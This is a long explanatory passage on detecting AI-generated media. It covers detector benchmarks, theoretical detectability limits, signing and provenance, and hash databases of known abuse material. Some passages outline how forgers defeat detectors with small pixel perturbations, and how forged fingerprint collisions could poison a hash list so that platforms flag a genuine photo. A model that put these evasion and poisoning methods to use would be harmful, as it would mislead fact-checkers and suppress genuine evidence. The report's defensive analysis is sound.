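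Young and colleagues rate a match as only possible when a fingerprint leads to a signed manifest, even if the hash matches the file exactly. This seems odd at first, because such a match should be as strong as one found through a watermark. A likely reason is that an exact copy would also contain the original watermark, so if the decoder can't find it, something may have gone wrong in the database or the check. This reason doesn't apply when the checker can't reach the watermark service, so the low rating seems too cautious in those cases.

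The high ratings also depend on the store being available and the signing service being secure. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of a manifest's statements only when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing happen online, so a watermark that survives perfectly doesn't make a manifest from an insecure camera trustworthy.

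## Detection from the file alone, and whether it can keep pace with generation

When a clip has no manifest, readable watermark or known original, a checker has only the file to examine. A detector gives the file a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be synthetic or manipulated. Somebody has to choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which the program calls the file fake. A detector with useful scores can still give poor answers if its threshold is badly chosen.

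### What detectors look for

Most detectors are neural networks trained on large numbers of genuine and fabricated files to give the fabricated ones higher scores. The training doesn't specify which differences between the files matter, so the network can learn the wrong ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) cites research in which detectors seemed accurate because the real and fake pictures in a dataset had been compressed differently.

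Other detectors exploit a known weakness of generators. Many image generators produce a small grid of values and then enlarge it. The crudest way to double a row of pixels such as 10, 20, 30 is to repeat each one, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30. The differences between neighbours are then 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, a regular pattern that ordinary scenes rarely have. Generators smooth the result, but a fainter pattern can remain. A frequency transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine repeating patterns, can reveal it.

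Video offers more to check. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a person's skin, and Intel's FakeCatcher looks for that change in the pixels of a face. Other programs compare the picture with the sound. When the minister says "hospital", the lips should close for the "p", but they may not if a cloned voice has been laid over old footage. Some programs also compare a speaker's mannerisms with earlier recordings of the same person, but that requires a reference. Erokhin and Komendantova (2026) point out in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* that make-up, poor light or a low frame rate can hide the pulse in a genuine video, and that future generators may learn to imitate it.

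People also use general-purpose vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as detectors by uploading a picture and asking whether AI made it. These models have no special training for the task, but they can respond to visible mistakes such as garbled lettering, and users need no extra software.

### A test of 36 image detectors

In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published a comparison of five commercial services, seven vision-language models and 24 open-source detectors on the same 100 pictures. They hand-picked 79 fakes and 21 genuine photos to be difficult. The fakes include face swaps on real selfies, stills from AI videos, and phone photos in which AI had changed only a small area. The team considers the phone photos the hardest, because a score for the whole picture mostly reflects the genuine part. Seventy-eight of the pictures were at most 256 pixels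 on the longer side, so they had already lost much of the fine detail that frequency methods need.

The unequal mix makes accuracy misleading. A program that answers "fake" every time gets all 79 fakes right and scores 79% without examining anything. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. If TP is the number of fakes caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of genuine photos cleared and FP the number wrongly flagged, then

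MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the program that always answers "fake", TN and FN are both zero, so the top of the fraction is zero and the MCC is zero by convention. A detector can score well only if it does well on both fakes and genuine photos.

They also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine files flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

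| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine photos cleared | Accuracy | MCC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 77 of 78 | 18 of 21 | 96% | 0.876 | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 66 of 79 | 19 of 21 | 85% | 0.646 | 0.890 |
| Gemini | Vision-language model | 41 of 79 | 20 of 21 | 61% | 0.389 | 0.700 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 28 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 49% | 0.322 | 0.923 |
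| dima806 | Open-source | 79 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 81% | 0.277 | 0.655 |
| Always "fake" | None | 79 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 79% | 0 | 0.5 |

The median MCC was 0.32 for commercial services, 0.20 for vision-language models and 0.06 for open-source detectors. But the type of tool is only a rough guide to performance. DRCT, an open-source academic detector, had an AUROC of 0.866, higher than any vision-language model. The commercial services ranged from Neural Defend's 0.876 to an MCC of 0.258 for Sightengine, which missed three quarters of the fakes.

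TruthScan shows how much the threshold matters. It scored fakes higher than genuine photos 92% of the time, but most fakes fell below the 0.5 threshold, so it caught only 28. A lower threshold would have caught more, but choosing one requires labelled examples that resemble the pictures a customer expects to check, and few customers have them. The open-source dima806 made the opposite error, calling 19 of the 21 genuine photos fake, yet it had the third-highest accuracy of all 36 detectors.

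The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the collection has so few genuine photos. Neural Defend flagged three of 21, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 36%. This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who receives mostly genuine pictures. Deshmukh and colleagues call the collection a stress test and warn against treating the results as a measure of accuracy in the field.

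### Video and sound

Detectors do worse on realistic video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and had them generate what followed. A forger could do the same with a news photo. Seven conventional detectors had AUROCs between 0.676 and 0.986 on public test sets. On the new clips, their averages fell to near chance (0.5), ranging from 0.439 to 0.573.

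Human reviewers also had trouble. They recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones and 40.7% of those from one commercial generator, Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook 633 generated clips for real ones. On those clips, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 54.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Two existing vision-language models, fine-tuned to detect AI video and tested in five configurations, caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after it.

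*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a detector trained jointly on pictures and videos. On high-resolution clips from recent commercial generators, it reached an average accuracy of 77.08% and an average precision of 95.10%. Average precision, like AUROC, measures how well the scores rank the files, so much of this detector's remaining error may also come from the threshold. The clips differ from the crisis videos, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work on those.

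Detection works better for sound. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams had to detect fake audio from generators that were absent from the training data. The winning systems scored 90.71% for speech and 96.10% for a mixture of speech, singing, music and other sounds, compared with 76.73% and 79.47% for the organisers' strongest baseline systems. The measure, Macro-F1, averages performance on genuine and fake audio, so a system can't score well by always answering "fake". Speech alone was harder than the mixture, probably because the organisers degraded the speech recordings with noise, compression and replay through a loudspeaker, but added no such distortions to the mixed set. The best systems' errors clustered on replayed speech and on certain generators.

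The best detector in *DetectZoo* (2026) had an equal error rate of 1.20% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from 2022. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it missed 1.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the genuine recordings. But in October, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) described a "generalization collapse" in specialised audio detectors that excel on some test sets and fail in harsher conditions.

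Detectors have shown similar drops before. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that had circulated on social media, the AUROC of open-source video detectors was about half what it was on older academic test sets. Many people conclude from this record that detection will inevitably fall behind generation. They argue that generated media are becoming statistically identical to real media, that forgers can adapt to any detector they can query, and that detectors are always trained on the output of older generators. The first claim would be the most damaging if true, because no improvement in detectors could overcome it.

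### Could generated media become undetectable?

The mathematical case uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of outputs. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if their outputs never overlap. Suppose every picture has one of three kinds of noise. The three kinds occur in 50%, 30% and 20% of genuine photos, and in 40%, 30% and 30% of generated pictures. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.1.

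At any threshold, the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine files it wrongly flags by no more than TV. If TV is 0.1 and a newsroom accepts false alarms on 1% of genuine pictures, no detector can catch more than 11% of the fakes. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, added up this limit across all thresholds and obtained

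AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV at 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes any detector can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.875 can still miss half the fakes. To catch 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated media has to be at least 0.89, so the two must still be very different.

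Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about text, but their theorem holds for any two sources, including a camera and an image generator. It is unclear whether the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated media is heading towards zero. Nobody can measure it directly for full-size pictures, because there are too many possible ones. For text, Sadasivan and colleagues made an estimate possible by sorting the vocabulary into five groups, and found that the output of larger versions of the language model GPT-2 was closer to human writing. This is reasonable evidence of a trend in text, but weak evidence about video.

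A generator could also make pictures that no person can tell from photos and still leave the same faint pattern in the pixels of every one, which would keep TV close to 1. Companies train generators to please customers, who don't care about traces they can't see. Liang and colleagues found that higher visual quality did not consistently make videos harder to detect. On videos generated from a text prompt alone, the seven conventional detectors had an average AUROC of 0.334, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate real clips as more likely to be synthetic. Reversing their scores would have given better results than chance, so the generated clips did differ measurably from real ones, but the detectors misread the difference. Developers can also keep TV high deliberately by adding a watermark, as Sadasivan and colleagues note.

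Compressing or resizing real and generated clips in the same way can never increase the TV between them, and usually reduces it by removing detail in which they differed. A clip may therefore be detectable when it leaves the generator but not by the time a fact-checker receives it. The fall from 46.0% to 1.4% after simulated sharing fits this explanation, although a fragile detector could also fail while the evidence was still in the file.

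In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) raise the more extreme possibility that a generator memorises a real photo and reproduces it. If the copy is exact, nothing in the file can distinguish it from the original. Exact copying therefore limits detection, but it is of little use to someone who wants a picture of an event that never happened.

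### When more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) answered in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is too pessimistic because checkers often have more than one sample. Suppose a noise pattern appears in 55% of generated pictures and 45% of genuine ones, which makes the total variation distance (TV) 0.1. A detector using this pattern is right about a single picture 55% of the time. If an account has posted 101 independent pictures, either all generated or all genuine, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. With 501 pictures, that rises to about 99%.

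In general, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If a new generator cuts TV from 0.1 to 0.01, the checker needs about a hundred times as many samples, but detection remains possible with enough samples as long as TV isn't zero. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes both results, which are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues consider a single sample while Chakraborty and colleagues let the number grow.

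Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account that might be a bot. The reasoning also applies to an insurer with a folder of photos from one claimant. It is much less helpful for the minister's clip, a single post from an anonymous account. The roughly 250 frames in ten seconds of video are not independent samples, because each nearly repeats the last and all come from one run of the generator. The bound also applies to whole clips, and the total variation between real and generated clips already includes everything the frames can reveal. A longer clip may well be easier to detect than a still, but to improve detection further, the checker needs more clips from the same source. A forger can prevent this by using a new account each time or by mixing in genuine footage.

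### Forgers who adapt to the detector

An attacker with a copy of a detector can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the picture's fake score. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, then recalculates and repeats. Hashmi and colleagues attacked six detectors this way in December 2025, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. A follow-up by Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (October 2026), extended the test to 20 detectors. The accuracy of OmniAID, which had been the highest, fell from 93.25% to 0%. D3 kept the most accuracy under attack, falling from 83.9% to 1.75%.

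The attack also made D3 classify as fake 98.8% of the genuine photos that it had previously recognised as genuine. A politician's supporters could use the attack on an embarrassing but genuine recording, circulate the altered copy and cite the detection results as evidence that the recording is fake.

These results apply to detectors that anyone can download. A company that offers its detector only through a website hides the calculations that the attack uses. The forger can still upload many variants and keep whichever scores lowest, but this is slower, and the company can limit the number of uploads or hide the exact score. Secrecy gives only partial protection because, as Erokhin and Komendantova note, changes that fool one detector can also fool others of a different type. Neither of the two studies attacked the commercial services in VendorBench-100, so they don't show how well Neural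 Defend, for example, would resist.

Hashmi and colleagues conclude that a detector should be able to return no verdict. Their own program tests whether a known generator could have produced a picture, without deciding whether the picture is fake. It works backwards from the picture to a possible input, then runs the generator forwards again. If the result closely matches the picture, the program labels the picture "plausibly deniable", since anyone with that generator could have made it. If none of the tested generators can rebuild the picture, the program certifies it as authentic. Hashmi and colleagues set the threshold for a match so that at most 1% of the generated pictures in their calibration set would be certified.

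This approach resisted the attack much better. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3, the authenticity score needed for a certificate was 0.0365, and attacked pictures raised the requirement only to 0.038. An attacker who generated 100 pictures from one prompt, picked the most promising and adjusted its pixels reached a score of only 0.0154. The test covered a single prompt, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Each check takes about 12 seconds per generator, which is fast enough for a newsroom but too slow for a platform that screens every upload.

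A certificate of authenticity shows only that the tested generators can't rebuild the picture. The method requires access to a generator's internal workings, which companies keep secret for commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT Image-2. A picture from a better, private generator could therefore receive a certificate because the public generators can't reproduce it. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a certificate doesn't prove that a camera captured the picture.

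They also warn that fewer and fewer pictures can pass the test. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, 1,116 scored above the threshold for a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 scored above the thresholds for generators from 2024. They rebuilt all the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and changed only the threshold, so the comparison shows that the thresholds have become stricter, not how well each generator could reproduce the collection. The pictures also included memes and AI art, so some should have failed. Still, a test that certifies about 2% of the pictures people post usually won't show whether a particular picture is real.

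Most forgers probably don't do any of this. Hashmi and colleagues set one threshold for people who are unaware of the detector and a stricter one for attackers, but they don't estimate how common each group is. Careless use of popular tools seems to be widespread. In the September audit of social media platforms, a third of the deepfakes researchers found by hand still had an AI label. Detectors can catch many such fakes, which is valuable to a platform with millions of uploads. They are less useful to an editor with one explosive clip, because a forger with a lot to gain will take more trouble.

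### Learning from yesterday's generators

Developers can train a detector only on the output of generators that already exist. Erokhin and Komendantova list results for 14 detectors of manipulated faces from DeepfakeBench, a standard comparison. The widely used Xception had an AUROC of 0.945 on data like its training material and 0.772 on other collections, where the best of the 14 reached only 0.788. These detectors date from 2018 to 2022, so the results show a long-standing weakness rather than how well current detectors perform.

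More recently, Hashmi and colleagues tested 20 detectors on ten image generators. They report that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on a generator from 2022 to 76% on generators from 2026, but their detailed results contradict this. FerretNet, a 2025 detector, scored 98% and 99.5% on the two generators from 2026. The 76% figure appears only as the score of another detector, D3, on Boreal FLUX.2, a modified version of a 2025 generator.

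| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | FLUX.1 (2024) | Boreal FLUX.2 (2025) | GPT Image-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE (2026) | 99.5% | 49.5% | 51% | 54% |
| OmniAID (2026) | 98% | 89.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| SICA (2026) | 95.5% | 97% | 70.5% | 70% |
| D3 (2025) | 81% | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| FerretNet (2025) | 50.5% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

PROBE, a 2026 detector, does best on a generator from 2022, which fits the pessimistic view that detection can't keep pace with generation. FerretNet doesn't fit that view, because it did almost perfectly on a generator that appeared after it. No detector in these results did well on every generator, so an editor who doesn't know which generator made a picture can't know which detector to believe.

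FerretNet's success is also somewhat suspect. Its accuracy rose from 49% on Stable Diffusion 3 to 98.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which came out in the same year. Several other detectors improved similarly, including DGS-Net, which rose from 42.5% to 94%. The two generators may differ in some important way, or the detectors may have responded to how the test pictures were prepared, the same problem that misled researchers with compressed datasets. In a separate test with other generators, FerretNet caught only 40 of 1,000 fakes.

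Detector makers usually respond to a new generator by retraining. They can download a published generator, produce thousands of examples and add them to the training data, or buy examples if the generator is a paid service. The audio competition suggests that detectors can cope with some generators even before retraining. Xie and colleagues allowed teams to train only on the material supplied, then tested their detectors on other generators. Some of those were closely related to generators in the training data. For example, teams trained on the speech generator CosyVoice and were tested on CosyVoice 2 and 3. The result is still useful because many new generators are updated versions of old ones, but an entirely new design would be a harder test.

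Retraining on major releases also misses the many modified versions. Anyone can train an adapter, a small add-on that changes a generator's style, and a detector's makers may never hear of it. When an adapter called Boreal was used with FLUX.1, OmniAID's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 57% and SICA's from 97% to 79.5%, while FerretNet's rose from 93.5% to 98%.

Detectors lag behind generators, but how much this matters depends on what share of fakes comes from generators newer than the detector's last update. That share is probably modest for ordinary content, because people keep using familiar tools, and higher for carefully prepared deceptions. The evidence against relying on a detector's verdict about a single important file is strong, but it doesn't show that detectors are useless for sorting large numbers of files or that they must get worse every year.

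### Should signing replace detection?

People often conclude from this argument that the effort should go into signing genuine media instead, but the main institutions involved don't go that far. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which has an interest here as a co-founder of C2PA, want public checking tools to show validated provenance by default. They give AI-based detectors a "complementary role", in the words of their chapter's title. C2PA warns against treating a missing signature as a sign of deception, so unsigned files have to be judged in some other way. The US standards agency, NIST, has supported public evaluations of detectors. According to Erokhin and Komendantova, official guidance holds that the absence of provenance or a watermark doesn't prove manipulation, so detection from content remains necessary in many settings.

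Forensic researchers disagree about how much detectors can do, but few want to abandon them. Erokhin and Komendantova recommend combining detection with provenance, watermarks and human judgment. Hashmi and colleagues want detectors that can abstain instead of always giving an answer, and Liang and colleagues call for detectors that cope better with new generators and the effects of sharing. Companies that sell detectors have an interest in saying that detection works, and Deshmukh and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures vendors advertise prominently. In their own test, five paid services ranged from an MCC of 0.876 to 0.258, which gives buyers good reason to ask for independent results on the kind of material they handle.

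Signing can't replace detection for pictures from tools that don't cooperate. A forger can download an open generator such as FLUX and run it without adding a manifest or a watermark. So few genuine photos are signed that a missing manifest won't expose the forgery. Comparison with known material also works without the forger's help, and it identified the photo of the Lahore fire. Deshmukh and colleagues and Hashmi and colleagues overlook this method when they describe detection as the only defence against unmarked content. They are right that only the file is left when there is nothing to compare it with. The detector's answer may still be unreliable, and often nobody will be able to tell whether a compressed ten-second video is synthetic.

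Old media raise the same problem. Cameras in 1974 did not digitally sign their pictures, so a forger can present a generated picture as a scan of a print from that year, and nobody will expect it to have credentials. An archive that signs its scans today can vouch for its own copies but not for a picture that appears elsewhere.

Trusting only signed media would also mean dismissing genuine evidence from people who don't sign because of cost or safety. Detection is a risk for them too, because a false alarm gives the people they accuse a technical-looking reason to deny genuine footage. A second recording from across the street is likely to help a witness to police violence more than a detector score suggesting that the first is authentic.

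Signed files sometimes need examining too. Buchanan's forged Pixel photo had valid credentials, so anyone who doubted it would have had to look for evidence elsewhere, including in the pixels.

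## Databases of known images and videos

Someone who finds an earlier copy of a picture may not have to judge its pixels at all. Lead Stories settled the TikTok post about 11 September by tracing the photo to a fire in Lahore, which no detector could have done. To make such searches routine, somebody has to maintain a reference database, a collection of vetted media or of codes computed from it. What a match means depends on what the collection contains:

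| Contents | Example | What a match suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or abusive material | Lists of known child sexual abuse material | The file is a copy of something that reviewers judged illegal | Whether the two files only happen to have similar codes |
| Debunked items | Database of Known Fakes | A fact-checker has examined this picture or a claim about it | Whether the picture itself is fake |
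| Authentic originals | National and news archives | The file derives from a recording in the archive | Whether someone has edited this copy |

The Lahore photo is real, but it belongs in a database of debunked items because its caption was false. If a newspaper reprinted it in an article about the Lahore fire, a search would return the same match. A checker therefore has to compare the new caption with the fact-check behind the entry.

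Child-protection organisations keep the best documented databases, which platforms use to find copies of abuse material. People call these databases hash lists because they consist of cryptographic hashes, fingerprints or both.

### From a report to an entry

An entry usually starts as a report from the public or a platform. *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, from Hungary's media authority NMHH, describes a system that 55 hotlines in 52 countries and Interpol use to share the web addresses of suspected material. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent it 61.8 million files in 2025, but only about half of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. NCMEC's software recognises files that analysts have already labelled, so the analysts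 can concentrate on new ones.

NCMEC adds a hash to its shared list only after at least three reviews of the file. Other organisations have different rules. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 experts and compared five organisations that maintain hash databases, without revealing which was which:

| Organisation | Reviews before entry | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Size of database |
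|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | No | 2–10 million |
| B | No fixed number; members add entries themselves | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One or more, depending on the content | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | Over 10 million |

Requiring several reviews reduces the number of innocent files approved by mistake, provided the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If each reviewer wrongly approves one innocent file in 100, then out of a million innocent files, one review would let 10,000 through, two would let 100 through and three would let one through.

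Rottier and colleagues tested this with reviewers from the Dutch police, who classified 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. Agreement was 89.4% when reviewers couldn't see earlier votes and 97.1% when they could. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most of the files fell into the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

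Agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.67 when they worked blind and 0.89 when they could see earlier votes. The blind result implies chance agreement of about 68%, since (0.894 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) = 0.67, where 0.894 is the raw agreement. Earlier votes may have drawn reviewers' attention to something they would have missed, or reviewers may have followed their colleagues. Even with the votes visible, at least one of three reviewers disagreed on 8.4% of the files, often because one reviewer recognised a picture as part of a known series and another judged it alone.

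A file can also pass "triple verification" even if some reviewers did not call it illegal. At Organisation A, a file with a split vote stays in the queue and may get more reviews until three votes match. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of calling a borderline file illegal, the chance that the first three all do so is 2.7%. The chance that the file enters the database rises to 16% if reviewing continues until either side has three votes.

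Each extra review also exposes another person to distressing material. Organisation E dropped its third review after concluding from an internal evaluation that it added little. A hotline expert called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers", while a police expert preferred a smaller, more accurate database. Two reviews seem enough for obvious cases, but the disagreements in the Dutch experiment are a good reason to keep a third for unclear ones.

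### What the audit of NCMEC's list measured

A wrong entry can affect every company that uses the list, so NCMEC commissioned an outside audit. Concentrix (2024), a company that provides content moderation, reviewed all 325,885 videos and 213,037 images then on the list, 538,922 in total. Two moderators independently compared each item with the definition in US federal law. They confirmed 99.99% and identified 59 exceptions:

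- 50 did not meet the definition.
- Five were cartoons or anime that did not meet it.
- Two were damaged videos that would not play.
- Two showed people who could have been either children or adults.

NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

The result is strong evidence that the list contained very little innocent material. Concentrix examined every item, so there is no sampling error. However, the moderators knew that each file was already on the list, which may have influenced them much as seeing earlier votes would. The nine moderators also worked quickly, making nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks while spending 40–65% of their time reviewing. If they worked 40 hours a week, they averaged about four to six seconds per review, including videos. That may be enough for a clear case, but it is very little for estimating a teenager's age.

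NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) says the moderators used NCMEC's own review system and protocols. Concentrix donated the work, which was worth $300,000. Neither fact suggests the result is wrong, but a second audit with different procedures would be a stronger test.

The audit didn't test matching, so its 99.99% figure is not the probability that a platform's match is correct. Even if every file on the list is illegal, an innocent holiday photo may have a fingerprint close to that of a listed picture and cause a false alarm. The audit also didn't measure how many altered copies the fingerprints miss, or how much illegal material was absent from the list.

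### Sharing and incompatible formats

Organisations pool their entries so that an online service doesn't have to deal with each organisation separately. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, made its hashes available through NCMEC's platform, according to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019). The IWF then had more than 420,000 hashes, and the platform had more than 3.5 million, including the IWF's. Companies contribute too. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google can hash newly identified material for its own collection. The report also includes the number of hashes Google has given to NCMEC.

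By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. Concentrix counted files in its audit, and one file can have several hashes, so the list hasn't necessarily grown more than twentyfold since then.

Companies use different kinds of fingerprint, especially for video. TMK+PDQF combines information from all the frames into one description of the video, while vPDQ keeps a code for each frame and counts how many frames match. Neither format can be converted into the other, because each discards information that the other requires, so a new fingerprint has to be computed from the original video.

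For abuse material, few organisations can hold those originals. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, therefore started a project with NCMEC, Google and Meta in March 2022. The coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that NCMEC and the non-profit Thorn first rehashed more than 220,000 videos into formats that work with Google's and Meta's systems. The project hashed another 435,000 in 2025, bringing the total to more than 784,000.

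### How a computer decides that two fingerprints match

The computer counts the positions at which two codes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so the distance between them is 2. The operator sets the largest distance that counts as a match. A higher limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

Suppose codes have 64 bits and unrelated pictures produce random ones. The chance that two codes differ in at most 10 positions is

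[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 64 positions. The top of the fraction is about 184 billion and the bottom is about 18 billion billion, so the chance is about one in 100 million. That sounds safe, but a platform with a million entries and ten million uploads a day makes ten trillion comparisons daily:

| Tolerance | Chance of a match between two random codes | False matches per day |
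|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 in 27 trillion | 0.4 |
| 6 bits | 1 in 220 billion | 45 |
| 8 bits | 1 in 3.6 billion | 2,800 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 million | 100,000 |

Checking 100,000 matches at 30 seconds each would take more than 800 hours, a day's work for over 100 people. If the uploads included 1,000 real copies, only about 1% of the matches would be correct. A tolerance of 4 bits nearly eliminates the false matches but misses copies whose codes have changed by 5 to 10 bits.

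Approximate matching also makes searching harder. A computer can look up an exact hash like a word in a dictionary, but a code that differs slightly may be anywhere in the list. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of two Meta fingerprints, describes search time as arguably the greatest obstacle to wide use by the police. One remedy is to divide each code into blocks. If matching codes can differ by up to 4 bits and each code has five blocks, the differences can affect at most four blocks, so at least one must match exactly. The computer can look up each block in an index and compare full codes only for the candidates it finds.

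### Why real pictures match more often than random codes

The bits computed from a real picture depend on one another, unlike the independent bits of a random code. Outdoor photos often have a bright sky above darker ground, for example, so the simple brightness method described earlier gives unrelated landscapes many of the same bits. In an extreme case, the 64 bits might come in 32 identical pairs. A tolerance of 10 bits would then allow five pairs to differ, and the chance of a false match would rise from one in 100 million to about one in 18,000.

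Many pictures are also nearly alike. An agency photographer may take ten frames of a minister in two seconds, television channels reuse the same graphics every night, and a shop may sell the same design on cases for different phones.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) measured the effect on a product catalogue of 98,985 images. They work for a provenance company but tested openly available methods from many developers. Two of the 64-bit fingerprints gave different pictures identical codes more than once per 100 million comparisons. Random codes match that often only with a tolerance of 10 bits. At that rate, the imaginary platform would have more than 100,000 false matches a day even with a tolerance of zero. A catalogue is an unusually hard case because it contains so many near-copies.

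Longer codes and fingerprints from machine-learning models do better. Kazempourradi and colleagues set each method's tolerance so that it made about one false match in ten million comparisons, then searched for altered copies:

| Fingerprint | Altered copies found |
|---|---|
| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | 42.7% |
| ISCC Image-Code, 256 bits | 45.8% |
| DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image model | 65.0% |
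| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection competition | 75.5% |

All the methods worked well on compressed and resized images, but their results differed more on cropped ones. When a crop kept 70% of each side, the 64-bit ISCC code ranked the right original first in 12% of searches, while DINOv2-S, a smaller version of DINOv2, did so in 91%. Screenshots that showed the picture inside a larger layout were even harder to match, and the best method found only 18% of the originals.

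These results depended heavily on how the researchers treated near-copies. When they counted every recoloured or remounted design as a different picture, the share of altered copies that each method found fell to about 24% or less. Grouping near-copies under one entry therefore mattered more than the choice of fingerprint. Grouping them works for a shop, but a news archive may need to know which of two similar frames somebody published.

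Kazempourradi and colleagues added an automatic second check that looked for matching details in the same arrangement in both pictures, but it didn't solve the problem. Near-copies passed because they share those details. When the check was strict enough to reject every false match in the data used to set the threshold, DINOv2-S found only 20.6% of the altered copies, down from 61.2%.

At a rate of one false match in ten million comparisons, the hypothetical platform would get a million false matches a day. To get only one a day, it would need a rate of one in ten trillion. The benchmark was too small to test even a rate of one in a billion, so a platform can't assume that good results on 100,000 pictures will hold at its own scale.

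### Collisions, poisoning and secrecy

An attacker can also create false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that changed pictures imperceptibly so that Apple's NeuralHash gave them the same code as an unrelated picture. They also cite attacks that forged matches with PDQ and PhotoDNA, two widely used fingerprinting methods.

An attacker can use such a collision to poison a database. For example, an attacker who wants platforms to remove a genuine photo of a protest could alter a piece of terrorist propaganda until its fingerprint matches the photo's, then report the propaganda to an organisation that maintains a hash list. The reviewers would correctly judge the propaganda illegal and add it to the list, and platforms would begin to flag the protest photo. More reviews of the propaganda wouldn't help, because the entry is correct. Somebody has to look at the photo that matched.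 Young and colleagues recommend access controls, logs and backups to guard against tampering with the database itself.

Some lists accept entries without review. Take It Down, another NCMEC service, lets people submit hashes of sexual images of themselves from before they were 18. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. A person's own device computes the hash, so the picture stays private, but NCMEC can't check what it shows. Platforms that use the list therefore have more reason to examine a match before acting on it.

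Organisations have good reasons to keep their lists of abuse material secret. Offenders could use a public list to see which files platforms can recognise, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from PhotoDNA and PDQ hashes. But secrecy also makes errors harder to find. If a government pressed an organisation to add a political cartoon, outsiders couldn't tell from the hash. An audit like NCMEC's, in which independent reviewers check the files and only the result is published, is a reasonable compromise, but it needs repeating as the list grows.

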